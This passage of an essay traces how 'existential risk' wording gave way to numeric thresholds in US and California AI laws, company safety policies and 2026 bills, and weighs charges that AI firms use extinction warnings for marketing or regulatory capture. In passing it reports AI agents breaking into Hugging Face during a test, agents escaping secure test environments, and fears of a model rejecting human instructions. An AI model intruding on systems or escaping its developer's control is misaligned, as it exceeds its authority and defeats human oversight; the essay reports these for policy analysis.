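The Future of Life Institute also used "existential" broadly. In February 2024, it published an open letter with The Elders, a group of former leaders, on four "existential threats": the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. The institute did not use the word in its next big campaign on AI.

That campaign began on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The main text of the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) does not name any particular disaster, but the preface lists several: economic obsolescence and disempowerment, "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity,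 and control", risks to national security, and finally "even potential human extinction".

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Several, including loss of control | Extinction | Several, with extinction last |
| What signers asked for | A pause of at least six months | A "global priority", with no specific measure | A prohibition until two conditions are met |
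| Covers a permanent AI dictatorship that kills nobody? | Yes | No | Yes |

The 2025 preface therefore restored the disasters that the extinction statement had left out. It also went well beyond Bostrom's category by including losses of freedom or work that might last only a few years.

The longer list gave people with little else in common a reason to sign. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, names the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the proposal simply required adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers thought might cause human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained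 that AI companies would "turn us all into slop junkies", a concern that even someone who considered extinction science fiction could share.

The announcement does not name the head of any leading AI company among the signers, although three had signed the 2023 statement. They could agree then that preventing extinction was important and carry on with their work, but a prohibition would have stopped them from building what several of their companies were openly trying to build.

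The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the new statement on the first day. The total later passed 134,000, over four times as many as the pause letter had. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the statement as building on earlier letters, including the center's own.

Krueger continued to put extinction first. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026), he argued that all other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. His argument does not depend on longtermism, but it singles out extinction less clearly than he suggests, because a permanent dictatorship could also defeat most of those efforts.

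## What laws and company policies say instead

Congress put "existential risk" into American law in December 2022, five months before the extinction statement, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) now defines the term as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". An early draft in the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) used "the risk of human extinction", which means the same thing. Neither version includes Bostrom's permanent loss of potential. A permanent world dictatorship that killed nobody would come under a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", which covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

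A third definition in the Act blurs this line by counting anything that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" among "global catastrophic and existential threats". Read literally, this covers a danger to the power grid even if hardly anyone would die. The Act's examples include pandemics, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, but it doesn't name AI.

The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess these risks with other departments, and to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) produced an assessment for them at RAND, a research organisation, and used both terms as the Act does. They examined AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and found that the overall risk had been growing and would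 probably keep growing over the next decade. One of the dangers they discussed under AI was "global human disempowerment". Under the Act, this is a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one as long as people survive, even if the disempowerment is permanent.

None of this obliges an AI company to do anything. The laws that do impose duties on AI companies, and the companies' own safety policies, use terms other than "existential risk."

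### An attack that kills 60 people

Suppose someone uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent, releases it in a railway station and kills 60 people. The table shows whether harm on that scale would reach each threshold. It lists company policies by the date of their wording because companies revise them often.

| Text | Term | Threshold | Do 60 deaths reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act, 2022 | existential risk | Human extinction | No |
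| US Act, 2022 | global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or setback to civilisation at the global scale | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | systemic risk | Significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society, that can spread at scale | Perhaps; there is no number |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | critical harm | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from some other causes | Probably; "mass casualties" has no number |
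| California SB 53, 2025 | catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | catastrophic risk | Large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
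| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | severe harm | No general number; the policy lists dangerous capabilities | Unclear |

Although the answer for OpenAI and Anthropic is "no", the companies could still have to restrict the model. Their policies are meant to identify dangerous abilities before anyone uses them, and a model that can help kill 60 people with a nerve agent might help kill thousands. The EU law is also based more on the model than on the death toll. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the relevant level of capability if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it.

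OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, defined catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and economic damage and added that "this includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". The 2025 definition of severe harm has no such clause.

In California the result depends on the weapon. SB 53, reprinted in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists three kinds of incident: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The nerve agent fits the first. But if a person used a model to write malicious software, stayed in charge throughout, and killed 60 patients by cutting off a hospital's electricity, the attack would apparently fit none of them. A conventional bomb built with a model's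 help would apparently not fit either. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, such as a military strike planned with AI, whatever the death toll.

The number was chosen late. An earlier version of SB 53, described in a California Assembly analysis, set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. The attack with 60 deaths would have met that threshold only if it had also seriously injured at least 41 other people.

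SB 53's death threshold is dozens of times lower than the "thousands" in the company policies, but the law still relies on each large developer to write its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must comply with the plans they publish. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the law covered five to eight companies and noted that most of what it regulates had previously been left to voluntary commitments.

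### Why lawmakers chose numbers

None of these texts gives a reason for avoiding "existential", but the changes in the California bills suggest one. An early version of SB 1047, as summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, let a developer declare a model safe only if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a "hazardous capability". It is very hard to prove that a model cannot do something. By the time the bill passed in August 2024, it instead forbade developers to use or release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, pointed out that the bill's test was now reasonable care, the ordinary standard in common law. Courts have long applied it to drivers and doctors. Governor Gavin Newsom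 vetoed the bill, and SB 53 replaced its undefined "mass casualties" with a number.

A court can count deaths and add up damage, but it could hardly establish that humanity had permanently lost its potential, because it would have to show that no later generation would ever recover. Extinction is easier to define, but no one would survive to bring a case.

A low threshold also means lawmakers don't have to decide whether extinction is likely. An AI that killed everyone with an engineered virus would also meet a threshold of 50 deaths, so a law against the smaller risk covers the larger one too. A legislator who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction can support such a law, just as a sceptical government could support the Bletchley Declaration.

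Even with a number, the definition leaves room for guesswork, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" and lawyers can argue for a long time about what was foreseeable. It is easier to prove that a company broke one of the specific duties that SB 53 attaches to the term. For instance, a company must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. The ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and would presumably apply to a company that exaggerated a danger as well as to one that hid it.

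The required level of probability matters at least as much as the number of deaths. When FPF's *California’s SB 53* compared New York's RAISE Act with SB 53, the New York bill was narrower because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That test would exclude the unlikely but enormous dangers that the early writers on existential risk cared about most, such as a 2 per cent chance that a model causes human extinction. SB 53's "foreseeable and material" standard could cover them. Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported that in December 2025 New York's governor proposed replacing the bill's text with California's, word for word. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly also begins its definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 does.

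California's definition has two weaknesses as a substitute for existential risk. It covers only harm from a single incident, so AI systems could gradually take over a country's economy and government without meeting the definition, even if people could never regain control. It also puts every risk above its threshold in the same category, whether a model might kill 51 people or eight billion.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, deals with the second problem. It copies most of California's definition, including both numbers, and adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the first kind of incident, which would probably cover the hospital attack. But the bill also includes a test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster and on whose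 lives count. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count as well, it means ten billion, which hardly any commercial benefit could outweigh. The bill's definition does not mention future generations, so a company and its auditor could end up repeating the old philosophical dispute over whether to count them.

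Anthropic used the same numbers in its own draft of a federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A judge could make some sense of evidence about a particular weapon, but it is hard to imagine a judge ruling on whether humanity would reach technological maturity.

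### The retreat from "safety"

For a while, even the word "safety" became politically awkward. On 11 February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told the AI summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

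The American institute that Kamala Harris had announced in London also dropped "safety" from its name. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports.

These changes had different purposes. Vance objected to caution itself. The British government kept the most severe dangers on its institute's agenda and dropped some of the present harms that Harris had wanted "AI safety" to include. Someone worried about extinction might have welcomed the narrower focus, although the word "security" fits terrorists' use of chatbots better than an AI that nobody can control. The institute still addressed the problem of control, launching a £15 million fund in July 2025 for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

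The word "safety" was back in Congress by the autumn of 2026. It appeared in the headline of *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, and the sponsors had chosen a full name for the bill that spelled SAFE.

### The bills of 2026

By then AI systems had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the heads of the largest AI companies had signed an accord with President Trump on voluntary measures such as safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described growing pressure on Congress to go further. Members of both parties had proposals but described the danger differently.

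| Proposal | Words for the danger | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | "catastrophic harm" | Developers must be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | "catastrophic risk" | Published safety plans and outside audits |
| Cantwell framework, October | "catastrophic harm" | Federal standards and continuous testing |
| American AI Security Act, November | Serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Review by the National Security Agency before release |
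| SAFE AI Act outline, November | "serious and immediate danger" | Federal safety requirements and emergency power to stop a model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | "superintelligent" AI | A permanent ban |

"Catastrophic" was the most common word, but it had no fixed meaning. It appears in a 2026 press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*. Senator Maria Cantwell applied it to cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and AI agents that escape from secure test environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. An agent could escape without harming anyone, so her list includes warning signs as well as disasters. The American AI Security Act is limited to national security. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day government review of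 what a model could do in cyberattacks or weapons development.

A bill can be strong without mentioning extinction. When Jacobs and the other sponsors announced the SAFE AI Act, they cited threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security, but not extinction. Yet in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged it stronger than both Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. They pointed out that it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight", which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill thus addresses the scenario Yudkowsky described in Oxford in 2008, an AI that keeps improving itself, without using his vocabulary. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

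Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They would prohibit a kind of system instead of setting a level of harm, so nobody would need to prove that a system would kill 50 people. But a court would have to decide when an AI had become superintelligent, which may be harder than establishing how many people were killed.

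None of these proposals had become law by 4 December 2026.

Politicians still used the older language when they explained why they wanted a law. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) of having heard about "the existential threat to humankind" for years. When Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in December, the press release, carried by Targeted News Service, opened with a promise of "commonsense regulations" for the most dangerous AI development. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reported state senator Josh Becker's view that AI poses an "existential risk", but his bill would require companies to spend a set share of their research on safety and to let outsiders verify it. A legislator can honestly use a frightening word to get attention and a measurable one in the bill,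 but people who know the debate only from speeches may think the law is about extinction.

Becker also compared AI to an aeroplane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing and asked who would board it. The comparison conveys the odds well, but passengers can refuse to fly, and people who never use AI would still die in an extinction.

### "Existential" for nations and industries

Even people lobbying for a law on existential risk did not keep to the narrow sense of the term. In 2022 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) supported a Senate bill closely related to the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. FAS's *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* referred to pandemics and climate change in general as "existential threats", though few pandemics could meet the Act's definition of existential risk.

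In July 2023, six weeks after the extinction statement, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike and called AI an "existential threat to creative professions". Its members feared that studios would scan performers and reuse their likenesses without consent or pay, and the union wanted protection in a contract. Its wording made clear that the threat was to these professions rather than to the human species.

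Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, argued for more electricity generation in September 2025 by saying that the real existential threat was not a degree of global warming but the possibility that the United States would lose the AI arms race for lack of power. He was using the older political phrase, since he was contradicting people who call climate change an existential threat, and the thing in danger was a country's position in the world. The remark is therefore not a clear case of co-option, even though it used a word associated with the dangers of AI to argue for building AI faster. People who feared extinction from AI had more reason to object to the policy than to the vocabulary, because a race with China would leave less time to make the technology safe.

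## The charge that AI companies use extinction warnings to sell and to shape the rules

Many critics think AI companies talk about extinction because they profit from it. They make two accusations, which need different evidence. One is that the warnings are advertising, because they imply that the companies' products are powerful enough to end the world. The other is that the warnings frighten lawmakers into passing rules that large companies can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. Either practice would co-opt the term "existential risk", because Bostrom and the others who first used it were not trying to sell a product or shut out a competitor.

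In a passage that the blog ayjay (2026) reprinted, Brian Phillips accuses AI companies of using extinction warnings to attract investment. He argues that they need enormous sums, which a product that makes life slightly easier would not attract. The head of Ford, by contrast, doesn't launch a pickup truck by explaining how much more lethal it will make the roads. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, makes both accusations, writing that executives want to make their software look more capable than it is and to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write.

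Extinction warnings can work as advertising to investors, customers or recruits without any change in the law, but they can keep out competitors only if they lead to a law. Whom that law protects depends on its details.

### Sam Altman at the Senate

The second accusation was already common when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities". He spoke of "serious risks" but did not mention extinction. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, so the large companies were not all asking for the same thing.

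Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* argued that established companies often welcome regulation because new competitors can't afford to comply with it. Mark Zuckerberg had told senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight of Facebook. Techdirt also cited an internal memo by a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, who thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. A licensing requirement could give them that advantage. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts open models, said that such a requirement would concentrate power in the hands of a few. The memo shows a possible motive for OpenAI, but it came from another company and isn't evidence of what Altman was thinking.

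Altman had told the senators that oversight should fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own (GeekWire, 2023). He later said that "regulatory capture is bad", according to DP Tribune. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. He added that the rules should exempt models below the threshold, and that start-ups and open-source models were important.

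A threshold protects competitors while they are small, but it would apply to a start-up as soon as its models were about as good as OpenAI's. That is when OpenAI would most want protection from the start-up and, if Altman was right about the danger, when the start-up's models would become dangerous. An executive could therefore have made this proposal out of either honest concern or self-interest.

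### Baptists and bootleggers

Three weeks after the hearing, the investor Marc Andreessen published the best-known version of the accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed an idea that economists use to explain Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competition. His Baptists are people who truly fear AI, and his bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers.

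On this theory, the bootleggers win even if the Baptists are sincere and right. Andreessen's example was the American banking reform of 2010. Its supporters wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but he said the big banks co-opted the reform and ended up larger.

Andreessen also suggested a version of the advertising charge by quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A developer who calls AI very dangerous also implies that it is very important, without seeming to boast.

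He conceded that it isn't enough to question people's motives, and gave two arguments against the danger itself. He said AI has no goals because it isn't alive, so it won't decide to kill people any more than a toaster will. This doesn't answer Bostrom's story of the AI that turns the solar system into a calculator, because the AI in that story doesn't have to be alive or malicious, only to have a badly specified goal. An AI's actions can be worrying whether or not it is alive. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in a test, as Alex Kantrowitz recounts in his newsletter, Big Technology.

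Andreessen also argued that believers in the danger cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong. This is a better objection, since a warning that no observation could disprove is hard to assess. But he then returned to motives, saying that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers" and comparing them to California's cults. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, joked that Andreessen seemed to think impugning motives was necessary but not sufficient. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely patient and compassionate when discussing its benefits, but as merely code when discussing its dangers.

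That October, Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* quotes his list of enemies, which he said were ideas, not people. He claimed that society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology for sixty years, under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He listed "existential risk" first, although the term's technical meaning was only 22 years old.

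Andreessen used the phrase to mean an attitude, hostility to technology, rather than a kind of disaster. This almost reverses its first meaning, since Bostrom counted a permanent end to technological progress as an existential disaster. Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. Bostrom's 2003 paper had also given some readers a reason to hurry, but Bostrom weighed that reason against the risk of extinction. Andreessen left out the risk because he did not believe in it.

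Under Andreessen's theory, opponents of regulation can be bootleggers too, including Andreessen himself. 404 Media pointed out that venture capitalists like him gain most if markets alone decide how people use AI.

### From Altman to Anthropic

By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. A different party was in power, and at a hearing about beating China he told senators that requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew (2025) reported. Fortune (2025) described his concern that ill-considered rules might slow America down.

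Critics then turned to Anthropic, which kept asking for regulation. The most prominent was David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, collects his remarks. In May 2025 Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said Anthropic was exaggerating them and had "an agenda". That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

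In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan, which he attributed to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a new body to test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where people queue for driving licences, and thought the delays would let China win. But he also feared that Anthropic might train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called a "recipe for Frankenstein". So he thought losing control of AI was possible, and partly blamed Anthropic for making it more likely.

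In Europe, critics accused the companies of using the warnings to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had delayed regulation for decades by asking for more research. He argued that AI companies found a new way to delay it, by talking about enormous future dangers while politicians were drafting laws about discrimination and deepfakes. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

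European governments also worried about falling behind in AI, so the order of events doesn't prove that the warnings weakened the Act. Kayser-Bril doesn't think the executives needed a secret plan. He says they more probably noticed that the story was powerful and kept using it. He thinks the warnings lead to too little regulation, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint that they lead to too much. Both could be right about different places, but a critic who wants to show that the warnings serve the companies has to say which result the companies wanted.

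### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

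Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him publicly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His figure was far more alarming than Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of 1 in 10, which covered a whole century and included disasters that people would survive, though both were personal judgements.

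Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate under competitive pressure. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He expected the company would have to cut corners as the race went on.

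The following weekend, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk broadly backed him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a general slowdown. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to AP.

In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks says that if Amodei thinks AI will end humanity, he should either explain how to make it safe or let someone else run the company. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks also told both companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, and that he would rather deal with harmful products through lawsuits than through a system of government approval. Sacks's challenge makes sense even if Amodei is sincere, whereas Trump's word implies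 that somebody is lying.

### The attacks on Coxon

Some people on the political right said Coxon was a plant. Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, quoted The Washington Post's judgement that they had "little evidence" for this. A commenter on Althouse's post claimed that Anthropic was still paying Coxon through a non-profit so that it could use regulation to hold back its competitors.

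Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, defended Coxon against this. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, said people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He also called it absurd to describe someone with over two years on a technical team at OpenAI as an entry-level employee.

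The evidence that Coxon had help with publicity was somewhat better. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarised an investigation by Pirate Wires, a technology publication whose reporters had seen an email in which a communications firm tried to arrange an interview with him for 9 September, the day after he resigned. When a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered, "Not at all." If the email is genuine, that answer was at least misleading. The firm's past clients included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who disagree about almost everything to do with extinction, so its involvement is weak evidence of who was behind the message. Pirate Wires did not dispute what Coxon said about AI.

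Ben Goertzel, who once directed research at Yudkowsky's institute and later mocked its "scary idea", thought the fear was heartfelt. But *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Coxon as a member of an organised movement who held these views before joining either company. If that is right, Coxon brought his fear into the industry from outside, which counts against the claim that Anthropic invented the warning to promote itself.

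Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six. Kantrowitz notes that whistleblowers can benefit from podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though he doesn't think this invalidates their warnings. Any such rewards for Coxon would come from criticising the AI companies, so they fit poorly with the theory that the warnings are advertising for those companies.

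### Whether the warnings are advertising

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that journalists were too ready to believe Coxon and Hubinger. He says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story, and complains that reporters assumed the people building the technology must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* said only "Wow. Oh my god." when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the programme that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

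Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making the extinction argument in 2001, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the claim that the industry imposed the story is historically wrong. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings. He has a stronger case that the companies gained from the story and that reporters treat their staff as authorities on it. Building a language model does not make someone an expert on how a society would respond to an attack by one. Ball also suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth, in which case the warnings would be more self-deception than trickery.

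Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". He joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. This version of the charge does not depend on anyone's motives, so evidence of sincerity cannot refute it. It does need evidence that the warnings bring in customers or money.

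Serazio's own research offers a partial test. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of empowerment for entrepreneurs. The companies' advertisements therefore seem to promise convenience, which would be odd if the companies thought fear of extinction sold subscriptions. They may pitch investors differently, because a technology that could transform the world is worth more to investors than one that writes emails.

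Marcus says venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time somebody warns that AI will kill everyone, and that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading companies richer. He gives no figures, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of better models and growing revenue. Meta and Nvidia have attracted plenty of investment under chief executives who argue against slowing down, so a company evidently doesn't need to frighten people to raise money.

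The best evidence that the warnings help the companies is about hiring. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News in *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* that doomsday arguments are tempting for the companies because they "recruit certain types of folks". Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* agrees that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts researchers, but argues that it does so because it is sincere. Anthropic's founders and early staff came out of effective altruism and had worried about the release of ChatGPT. Researchers who fear AI would presumably notice if their employer only pretended to share their fear.

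Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* quotes posts in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and that he heard the same people express fear privately. If executives were exaggerating the danger for effect, one would expect them to sound calmer in private. The account comes from one former employee, but Hubinger confirmed part of it, and neither had an obvious reason to make their companies look reckless.

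### What Altman wrote in 2015

Another test of the accusation is what founders said before they had anything to sell. Early in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and repeated its point that an AI could wipe people out without hating them, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

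In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. He wanted a new American agency to watch for signs of progress, and strict safeguards beyond "a certain checkpoint", such as keeping the work on computers with no outside connection. So the agency and threshold he proposed to the Senate eight years later were not invented by a company to protect its lead over open-source rivals. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" (Amodei). The others included Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then well known among people who worried about existential risk. He and Amodei were therefore discussing the risk before either headed an AI company.

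The same posts could also support a cynical reading, though. Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and suggested generous research funding for groups that followed the rules. He soon ran a group himself, and presumably counted it among the good guys. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that in June 2015 he told an interviewer that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He was then head of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups.

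So Altman discussed the danger alongside the business opportunity from the start. His early posts are good evidence that he did not make up the danger to sell ChatGPT, but they can't show why he has raised or dropped the subject since.

### Whether the companies wanted to keep out competitors

Altman's reversal in 2025 is hard to reconcile with either the claim that licensing was a plan to protect OpenAI or the view that he was acting only out of fear. By then the company had more to protect and still faced competition from open models, yet he argued against the approval system that was supposed to shield it. The simplest explanation is that he told each group of senators something close to what it wanted to hear, though he may also have changed his mind about China or regulators.

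Anthropic has been more consistent. In June 2026 Amodei asked governments to regulate AI models as seriously as cars and aeroplanes, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Such rules could protect Anthropic if compliance were expensive. But under the company's draft bill, the government could block a model only after persuading a federal judge, which is a much lighter restriction than the queue for approval that Sacks described. California's law covers only a handful of companies, which shows that legislators can write rules whose costs fall mainly on the leading developers.

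The clearest case of a conflict with competitors concerns open models from China. In July 2026, Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting to brand these models as products of intellectual property theft, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He said this would discourage American start-ups from using them, and gave the example of Cursor, a coding company that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. If Sacks described Anthropic's position fairly, it would hurt smaller rivals. But the argument he attacked was about theft, not extinction.

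None of this rules out regulatory capture in the future. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that frightened people may give power to those who do not deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. A government that believed only a few companies could handle dangerous AI might well give them special privileges, even if the companies had not asked for them.

The accusation about competition became a legal claim on 18 September 2026, when, AP reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. On this theory, the companies were agreeing to compete less with each other, at their customers' expense, rather than shutting out newcomers.

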